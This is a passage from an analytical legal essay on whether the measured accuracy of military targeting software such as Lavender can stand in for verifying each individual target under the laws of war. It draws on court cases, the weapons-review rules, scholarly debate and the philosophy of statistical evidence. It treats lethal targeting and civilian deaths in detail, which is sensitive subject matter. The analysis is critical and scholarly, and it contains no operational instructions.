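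The attack most like a classification problem took place near Djakovica in Kosovo, where NATO aircraft struck vehicles carrying refugees and killed about 70 to 75 people. A pilot had seen villages burning one after another and three dark green vehicles near the newest fire, and concluded that the vehicles belonged to Serbian forces. Another aircraft then found a large convoy, which NATO recorded as a verified military target three minutes before bombing it. NATO later cited proxies for military status, namely the convoy's movement, size, shape, colour, spacing and speed. From the attack altitude of about 15,000 feet, the vehicles looked military to the naked eye, but on the cockpit video they looked like tractors.

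During the attack someone pointed out that Serbian convoys did not usually travel in such numbers, and at around 1 p.m. commanders suspended the bombing until they could verify the target. The committee thought the aircrews could have benefited from viewing the target from a lower altitude earlier, but it did not find enough recklessness for criminal charges.

The ICTY committee also considered the whole campaign, writing that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. This gives some weight to overall reliability, but the committee was judging precautions after the event, in a campaign where aircrews had tried to identify the particular target they were attacking.

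### Israel's targeted killings

In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a request by two human rights organisations to ban the policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The court held that the legality of each killing depends on its own circumstances, and declined to ban all such killings or to approve them all. It did not examine the evidence for any particular strike.

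The court treated the militants as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it set conditions for attacking them based on customary law. Before an attack, the army needs thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and actions, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. If there is doubt, it must verify carefully before attacking. It may not kill someone it could arrest without too much risk, and the expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate.

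The court also required an independent investigation after each attack, including a check on whether the army had identified the right person. These investigations would give an army some of the verified facts it needs to measure how often its targeting is wrong. But the ruling concerned killings of suspects whom the army had picked out individually, and did not address how much verification is feasible in a war with tens of thousands of potential targets.

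### The house in Chora

The most detailed judicial examination of the evidence for one target comes from the Netherlands. On the night of 16 to 17 June 2007, Dutch forces bombed a walled residential compound in the Chora district of Afghanistan, and relatives of the dead sued the Dutch state. Bamnios's *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* reproduces parts of the District Court of The Hague's judgment of 23 November 2022. The Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) explains that the court decided the case under domestic tort law, although the dispute was about the law of war.

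The Taliban had attacked in large numbers on 16 June and pushed the Dutch and their allies back to an area of about four square kilometres. The court accepted that the circumstances were extreme. But the fighting had subsided some hours before the aircraft bombed the compound the Dutch had numbered 4131, at 3:10, 3:32 and 3:43 in the morning. The court therefore expected the state to explain as precisely as possible why the commander had considered this particular compound a military target.

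The state had two pieces of evidence from the previous day. A map of the fighting at 6:58 a.m., about 20 hours before the bombing began, showed enemy units in the area around the compound. At about noon, about 15 hours before the bombing, a Dutch platoon came under fire from the compound's direction. Neither showed that anyone had fired from inside the compound, and the Taliban had been moving through the area. The court also took into account the compound's strategic position near a narrow passage and a dry riverbed, which the state had pointed to, but it found no evidence that anyone had verified the assumption that fighters were using the compound.

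The state conceded that the map and the gunfire could not justify the bombing without more recent information. It argued that intelligence about Taliban commanders inside the compound had probably existed, and that the army had not recorded everything. The court found this too vague, because the state could not show that the intelligence existed or link it to a particular time.

The court applied the reasonable-commander test and held that the state had not adequately answered the claim that there was too little information to treat the compound as a military target. It ruled that the bombing violated the principle of distinction and ordered compensation. It did not find that the compound was civilian, and it left open whether the army had also breached the separate duty to take precautions. The judgment is therefore stronger authority on how much information an attacker needs about a target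 than on which checks are feasible.

A controller had confirmed that the compound in the pilot's sights was the one on the target list, and the aircraft hit only the intended buildings that night. In Wolf's terms, the Dutch had identified the compound correctly but could not show why it was on the list.

Corder (2023) reported on 3 February 2023 that the Dutch government would not appeal. The judgment therefore became final, as Prakken d'Oliveira's *No appeal against judgment concerning bombing of Chora June 2007* notes. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Chora Plaintiffs vs the Dutch State*, the defence minister told parliament that there must have been intelligence identifying the compound as a military target, but that the state could not substantiate this. The judgment binds only the parties, and courts elsewhere could reach different conclusions. The practical lesson for an army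 is to record the evidence about each target and how old that evidence is.

### Testing the system

Article 36 of the Protocol separately requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This weapons review normally takes place before the armed forces adopt the weapon, when nobody yet knows which targets they will attack with it.

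It is unclear whether Article 36 covers decision support software. The article does not mention software, and a program that only shows names to an analyst does not injure anyone by itself. Armies also use maps and databases to choose targets without reviewing those tools as weapons. But "method of warfare" is a broad term, and software that largely determines whom an army kills could reasonably fall under it. Wolf cites a 2020 article by Klaudia Klonowska on the review of these systems under Article 36.

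Whether software should be reviewed as a weapon may depend on how an army uses it. There is little reason to review Lavender as one if it was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, as the IDF says, but the case is much stronger if the army adopted its lists wholesale, as Abraham's sources say.

An army would have legal reasons to test its software even without a formal review. If Wolf is right that Article 57 applies to the choice of method and features, the army must take feasible steps to find out how often the software is wrong before relying on it.

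The United States has separate rules for testing. The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires developers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to test them under realistic conditions, and to test them again after changes, including those that result from machine learning. It also requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, however well the weapons performed in testing. The directive is about weapon systems, so it does not clearly cover a program that only proposes targets to people.

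As with the vehicle near Barisha, the bombing at Chora would have passed a test of the technology alone, because the guided bombs hit the intended buildings.

The table compares the legal duty with a sample-based accuracy check like the one reported for Lavender.

| | Sample-based accuracy check | Legal verification |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A system's nominations as a whole | The person or object that an attacker intends to strike |
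| Timing | When analysts draw the sample, possibly weeks before an attack | During planning and up to the attack itself, with a duty to cancel if the target proves not to be military |
| Evidence | Reviewers' verdicts on a random selection of nominations | The information reasonably available about this target, recent enough to reflect its present status |
| Treatment of doubt | Appears as an error rate, a margin of error and a count of unclear cases | The attacker must presume civilian status if the doubt is serious enough, and otherwise use feasible means to resolve what remains |
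| Person responsible | The staff who run the check and the commander who relies on its result | Those who plan or decide on the attack, and anyone carrying it out who is able to stop it |

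## Whether a system's reliability can count as verification

Several lawyers argue that software such as Lavender can help an army verify its targets, or that human judgement is a poor standard to hold machines to. Few would go as far as the Israeli officer who thought that the targets Lavender nominated were "statistically" fine. Philosophers debate the related question of whether a fact about a group, such as a 90% accuracy rate, is evidence about any one member of it.

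### The case for relying on a tested system

Nobody who approves an attack can be completely certain about the target. Informers can lie, translators can mishear, and drone pilots can mistake a shovel for a rifle. Analysts deal with this partly by giving more weight to an informer whose last ten reports were right than to one with no track record. A sample-based accuracy check gives software a track record too, often a better documented one. If an army may rely on an informer's record, it is fair to ask why it may not rely on the software's.

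People also make mistakes, especially in war. Heller (2023) used this point to defend autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, and he answered his critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025). He argues that bias, anger, fatigue and fear distort soldiers' decisions, and that no training exercise can safely reproduce the fear of death. He would let a state use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the weapon could comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and the state would have to prove it. If the weapon passes that test and kills fewer civilians, he sees no moral argument for preferring the humans.

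The same reasoning applies to software that only nominates targets. If exhausted analysts are right about 80% of the people they nominate and a system is right about 90%, the system makes 100 fewer wrong nominations on a list of 1,000 names. An army that kept the analysts simply because they were human would put 100 more civilians at risk.

But this argument supports using the system, not skipping the review of its nominations. Suppose reviewers reject half of the system's 100 wrong nominations and one in 20 of its 900 right ones. That leaves 855 right and 50 wrong, so precision rises from 90% to about 94.5%. Review lowers precision only if reviewers reject a larger share of the right nominations than of the wrong ones. A vengeful reviewer who approves everybody leaves the list no worse than it was. Human error is therefore a weak reason for dropping individual verification, and the time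 that verification takes is a stronger one.

### What Schmitt, Mimran and Dahan accept

The most prominent legal defence of Israel's systems comes from Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at West Point who co-wrote the formula for weighing doubt. In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army used the systems. He relies on media reports, Israel's explanations, his own experience and discussions with targeting experts, and he largely accepts the IDF's description of Lavender as a database.

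In Schmitt's example, the army intercepts a call from a suspect's phone about a coming rocket attack. An analyst uses Lavender to retrieve everything the army has collected on the suspect, judges whether he is a lawful target, and passes that conclusion to a more senior analyst. Schmitt argues that using Lavender this way can bring up information the analyst would have missed, replace stale data and leave more time for each assessment. He thinks that failing to use such a system would arguably sometimes breach the duty to take precautions.

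He also thinks critics have taken the reported 20-second reviews out of context, because armies normally verify targets in several steps. But he calls reports that some analysts accept whatever the systems produce "especially troubling", and says the systems are no replacement for sound intelligence analysis. His defence therefore doesn't cover approving a system's targets in general after checking only a sample.

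Mimran and Dahan (2024), writing from Israel, take a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*. They accept Lavender as a tool for gathering intelligence early in the creation of a target. By their account, an intelligence officer's proposal then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers check both the facts and the law, and sometimes reject the target. If Abraham's report is accurate, they find the practice it describes alarming. They want every target to be separately approved by another authority and examined in the target room, "without exceptions".

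Whether a target room provides verification depends on what its staff check. A lawyer who asks whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive usually assumes that the man is a militant. If everyone in the room assumes this because Lavender nominated him, four more people have approved the strike without anyone checking whether he is a militant. Mimran and Dahan rely on the IDF's stated procedure, whereas Abraham's sources said no later step rechecked whether a junior target was a militant. If the sources are right, this defence depends on a safeguard that was missing.

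### The missing human baseline

An army needs to know how often people are wrong before it can claim that software is more accurate. Bo (2025) replies to Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that such statistics are lacking for human targeting, partly because of military secrecy. She also objects that an accuracy rate measured on one sample may not hold in new circumstances.

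Heller concedes that the lack of statistics is a legitimate concern, but he points to psychological studies of decision-making, extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot, and figures on misidentification in Afghanistan and Iraq. He adds that Bo's objection about new circumstances also applies to people, since no army can train its soldiers for every situation they will meet.

The second reply is good, because an analyst's past record can also go out of date. The evidence on human error is less helpful in Lavender's case. Soldiers who shoot badly or mistake a truck for a tank under fire are doing a different job from an analyst who researches a man over several days. Lavender should be compared with the slower procedure it reportedly displaced, but no error rate for that procedure is public. By Heller's standard, the state has to supply one before it can claim that the new method is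 at least as good.

Heller expects machines to outperform soldiers soonest in the air and at sea. He thinks this may take decades in close fighting in dense urban areas, or never happen there. He argues that machines can apply the law of war because it depends mostly on visible things, such as a uniform or raised hands. His argument is weakest for cases like a man asleep at home in ordinary clothes, who displays no such sign, so software has to infer his status from records.

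An army could measure the baseline by testing the software on past cases and having analysts work through the same cases using the earlier procedure. It would have to count errors across the whole process, because one step can be accurate while another fails. If nominations are right 90% of the time, the tracking software finds the right man 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 81% of strikes will be aimed at an actual militant.

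Bo makes the related point that people and machines influence each other so much that their errors are becoming hard to separate. After the strike on the school in Minab, for example, an internal report blamed human error and denied that the technology had caused the misidentification. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects that targeting systems shape how staff process intelligence and reach decisions, so a person's mistake may not be independent of the system. An army that classified every such case as human error would make its software look more reliable and its staff less so.

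Even a fair comparison of error rates would leave out the number of targets. *The 'Need' for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) cites a report that Israel's army previously generated 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel could generate 100 a day. If analysts got a fifth of the 50 wrong, they would make ten errors a year. A system with half their error rate would make ten errors a day. The system would still make fewer errors for any given number of targets, but an army that adopted it to attack far more people could kill far more civilians by mistake.

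### Whether a further check was feasible

Bo and Dorsey argue that using a system with 90% accuracy means knowing in advance that one in ten of its targets will not be legitimate. That knowledge can't make an attack unlawful in itself, since every method gets some targets wrong, including careful research by hand. But a measured error rate gives a commander a definite reason to look further. A commander who has just learned that about 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong would struggle to claim that nothing suggested a need to check.

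The law requires the further check only if it is feasible. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, argues that commanders must take enough time to verify a recommendation thoroughly, learn which sources it rests on and seek other information if necessary, but she admits that it is unclear how much time is enough. In a shorter Lieber Institute article, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, she argues more firmly that a 20-second check of whether the target is male cannot satisfy the law, even if officers do it only occasionally.

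Andersin notes an argument that an army with facial recognition software may be legally required to use it to verify a target's identity, much as Schmitt thinks the law might sometimes require using Lavender. Both see the software as adding to verification. But Andersin points out that recognising a face establishes who a man is, not whether he is a lawful target, and that poor light and awkward angles make false matches likely in a place like Gaza.

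More checking seems to have been possible in at least some cases, since vetting reportedly took hours for some nominations and minutes for others. Bo and Dorsey also quote an Israeli source who said that forces had shelled a wide area around a phone's approximate location to save time, "instead of doing a little more work" to find the target. Neither report shows that forces could have checked every junior militant for longer, since spending hours on one man would have left less time for others.

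Schmitt writes that soldiers can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying someone who may have taken part in the fighting and is not currently in a firefight takes far more effort. The men whom the army reportedly bombed at home were much closer to the second case. They were not firing at anyone when the aircraft arrived, and the tracking software had been built to find them at home, so the army could often expect another opportunity. Waiting was still a risk, because a real militant might fight the next day. But the army has to weigh that risk for each target, and under a general approval no one has occasion to do so.

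### Who created the time pressure

Militaries can run short of time because of what the enemy does or because of how they choose to fight. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* calls the first inherent scarcity of time and the second induced scarcity. A ship's crew with ten seconds to respond to a missile did not choose that deadline. A targeting cell that has to approve a name every minute may be short of time only because its software produces names so quickly and its commanders want to attack everyone named.

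Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if a military's own choice of an AI system leaves less time for verification, the military cannot use that lack of time to justify failing to take a feasible precaution. Otherwise, it could weaken its legal duties by adopting faster software.

The principle is persuasive, but the two kinds of pressure are rarely easy to separate in war. Israel did not choose the attack of 7 October, and each militant it left alive might have fired another rocket. But it also decided to add every junior member of Hamas's military wing to its list of human targets, and officers described demands for more targets. A reasonable test is what the army would lose by attacking fewer people and checking each one. The shortage is real if soldiers or civilians would probably die during the delay, but the army has created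 it if the main loss would be a lower daily total.

Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states guarantee meaningful human control, reliability and explanations that users can understand. The moratorium could also stop some protective uses, such as finding a report that contradicts the case against a suspect. Supporters of the moratorium can answer that armies have adopted these systems faster than they have tested them, and that analysts can search for contradictory reports without software that nominates targets.

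Human Rights Watch also warns against treating probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. Mimran and Dahan note that the ICRC considers human control and judgement essential. This argument is strongest when the question is legal rather than factual. A probability can help establish whether a man works for Hamas and whether he is a bookkeeper or a rocket engineer, but no accuracy rate determines whether the law allows an attack on a bookkeeper.

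### What a base rate shows about one person

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example of the wider problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo sells 499 admissions, but the organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, so 501 got in without paying. There are no tickets or witnesses, and the organisers sue one spectator chosen at random. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely than not, and the chance that he did not pay is 50.1%.

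Most people think the man in seat 12 should not lose. If he did, the organisers could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. A higher percentage does not clearly remove the difficulty. If 900 people had climbed the fence, the only evidence against him would still be what other people did.

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that individualised evidence has to be causally connected to the disputed fact in an appropriate way. In one of her cases, a taxi injures a woman at night, and the only evidence about whose taxi it was is that the Red Cab company runs six in ten of the town's taxis. If a witness says the taxi was red and she is right, its colour helped to cause her testimony. Red Cab's market share has no such connection to the accident, and would be the same whichever company's driver was responsible.

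David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher used a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the spectator had paid, the organisers would still have counted 1,000 people and 499 payments, and would still have believed that he probably had not paid, so their belief is insensitive. A belief based on the testimony of a witness who watched him climb the fence would probably have been sensitive.

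They argued that courts should value sensitivity for its effect on people's behaviour, not for its own sake. If a court will hold a spectator liable on the attendance figures alone, paying does almost nothing to protect him, so he has less reason to pay. The argument partly applies to war. If an army attacks men because they resemble militants, a man gains less safety by refusing to join the militants.

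The usual reply, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed at length, is that individual evidence is statistical too. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see something in good light are usually right about it. Individual evidence can also be weak. Suppose 5% of a population belong to an armed group, and an informer is right 70% of the time about members and civilians alike. If he says that a man picked at random from this population is a member, the chance that he is right is only about 11%. His claim is individual evidence, but it is much weaker than a nomination from a list with 90% precision.

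This reply does not refute Thomson's distinction, which concerns what the evidence depends on, not whether it is probable or certain. But the reply does show that individual evidence is not enough by itself, since an army that ignored how rare militants were would trust its informers far too much.

### Applying the tests to a target list

A man on a target list differs somewhat from the rodeo spectator. The organisers picked the spectator at random, while software like Lavender reportedly nominates a man because of his own calls, contacts and movements. His nomination is more like a witness's statement, and the 90% figure is like the witness's record of accuracy. His score might have been different if he had acted differently, but unless his file was in the sample, the 90% figure would be the same because it comes from other men's files.

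The table applies both tests to four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Could his membership have caused it? | Would it probably be absent if he were a civilian? |
|---|---|---|
| A sample found 90% of nominations correct | No, if he was not in the sample | No |
| He discusses his role in the armed group on the phone | Yes | Yes, if the voice and translation are right |
| He often calls known members | Yes, if the calls concern the group's work | Not if the members are his brothers |
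| He has changed phones several times | Yes, if he is avoiding surveillance | Not if bombing has repeatedly displaced him |

A score that combines many such signs can pass both tests for one man and fail them for another, even if both receive the same number. The false-positive rate does not show which man is which. In the example system, fewer than one civilian in 200 crosses the threshold, but a particular man's nomination may still not be sensitive. If he had never joined the group, he would probably still have the same brothers, neighbours and school friends, and therefore many of the same calls, so he would be far more likely than the average civilian to cross the threshold.

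A court can also question a witness about the light and the distance. A reviewer who never opens the file cannot question a score in this way, and does not know whether it reflects orders to fire rockets or family calls. If he approves the man as a target anyway, his only grounds are that the software picked the man and is usually right. A good explanation of the score would let him examine it, and Mimran and Dahan recommend giving users one. If the software cannot provide an explanation, he has to look for other evidence.

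Most of the philosophical work concerns courts, and some of it does not apply well to war. A court that holds someone liable says that he did something wrong, but an army may lawfully attack a conscript who has done nothing wrong. The complaint that statistics are an unfair basis for blame therefore does not directly apply to targeting. A civilian's complaint is instead that he has kept his protection from attack and loses his life because of a pattern he happens to share with fighters.

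Heller considered a similar question in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), an earlier article on US drone strikes known as "signature strikes". These targeted people because of their behaviour or surroundings, when the United States did not know their names. He judged some signatures legally adequate, such as transporting weapons for an enemy group, and others inadequate, such as consorting with known militants or being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity. The difference was in what a signature would establish if it were accurate. Transporting weapons for the enemy can make someone a lawful target, but knowing a militant cannot, even if many militants know one another.

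Lavender reportedly differs by combining weak signs to estimate membership, instead of treating any one as sufficient. Combining them can produce strong evidence if they are independent. A man's ten calls to a cousin, his place in the cousin's WhatsApp group and his visit to the cousin's house are not three independent signs, because they all reflect the same relationship.

Who bears the mistakes is also a question of fairness. In *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017), which concerns self-defence, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger treats rules about reasonable mistakes as a way of distributing the risk of error, and objects to rules that place that risk on people because of their race. A similar objection can apply to a targeting score that puts more risk on displaced people, who cannot easily stop changing addresses.

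### When a court accepted a sample

American judges have faced this problem in practice. In *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996), victims of torture, summary execution and disappearance in the Philippines, or their families, sued the estate of the former president Ferdinand Marcos. After a jury found the estate liable, the trial court had to set compensation for 9,541 claims, too many to try one by one.

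A computer picked 137 claims at random. A court-appointed expert oversaw the questioning of those claimants under oath and recommended rejecting six claims, though the jury rejected only two. The court used the sample results to calculate the compensation for the other claimants in each of the three groups, who would share it equally. The estate objected that it had lost the chance to contest most claims individually.

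The appeals court upheld the method. It acknowledged a somewhat greater risk of error than in individual trials, but reasoned that the estate's interest was in the total it had to pay, not in how the claimants divided it. Trying every claim would also have made it practically impossible for the victims to recover anything. Judge Pamela Rymer dissented on this point, arguing that if the class was too large for causation and damages to be proved properly, the case should not have gone ahead as a class action.

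Two rejected claims out of 137 is about 1.5%. The 95% interval is 0.4% to 5.2%, or roughly 40 to 490 of the 9,541 claims. The court did not need to know which claims these were. Overpayments and underpayments can offset each other, so the total can be about right even if individual awards are wrong. Someone who is underpaid can also get more later, and a court can order repayment of money obtained by fraud.

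None of this works for an attack. An army that is 90% sure that each of 1,000 people is a militant cannot reduce the harm to each person by 10% to reflect its doubt. If it attacks them all, it kills 100 people who should have been safe, and sparing a militant elsewhere does not make up for any of those deaths. A later payment goes to the relatives, so it cannot compensate the people killed. The sample in *Hilao* also helped victims to recover from an estate that a jury had already found liable. A sample of target nominations instead helps the attacker, when nobody has yet established anything about most of the people it affects.

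US courts have since become more cautious about sampling, even when only money is at stake. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to calculate back pay for a huge class of employees from a sample, which it called "Trial by Formula". In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), it allowed workers at a meat plant to use average times for putting on protective gear, because each worker could have relied on the same evidence in an individual case. The workers did similar work, and their employer had not kept adequate records. The people on a target list can differ from one another much more than those workers did, and the army has files on them.

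### Sufficient, relevant or irrelevant

An officer who says that a 90% result is enough to approve every name treats reliability as sufficient. This view is strongest in an emergency that allows no other check. A ship's crew may have to trust its radar software about an incoming missile because the missile will hit before anyone can check. But the crew's trust is justified partly by the software's record and partly by the lack of any alternative. If the crew had another minute and a second sensor, the same record would not excuse ignoring the sensor, as it would if reliability were sufficient.

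At the other extreme is the view that a system's reliability is irrelevant to the single case, and that only evidence that depends on this man's own conduct may count. This view protects him from an argument that applies equally to everyone on the list. But it would also stop an analyst from considering how often an informer had been right before, and leave a commander no basis for choosing the more accurate of two systems. An attacker also has to judge how serious a doubt is, which requires some use of probabilities.

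On a middle view, reliability is one input into verification. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify targets includes taking steps to ensure that the software is accurate. Wolf reaches a similar result by applying the duty to every stage at which someone could make a mistake. A system's accuracy rate can justify using it to find leads, or rule out that use if the rate is low.

This view risks counting the same evidence twice. A reviewer who starts with odds of nine to one that a man is a member may open his file, find frequent calls to known members, and feel surer. If such calls are three times as common among members as among civilians, treating them as new evidence would raise the odds to 27 to one, or about 96%. But the software had already used those calls to nominate him. If it took full account of them, the chance is still 90%, and the reviewer has not verified anything by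 finding them again.
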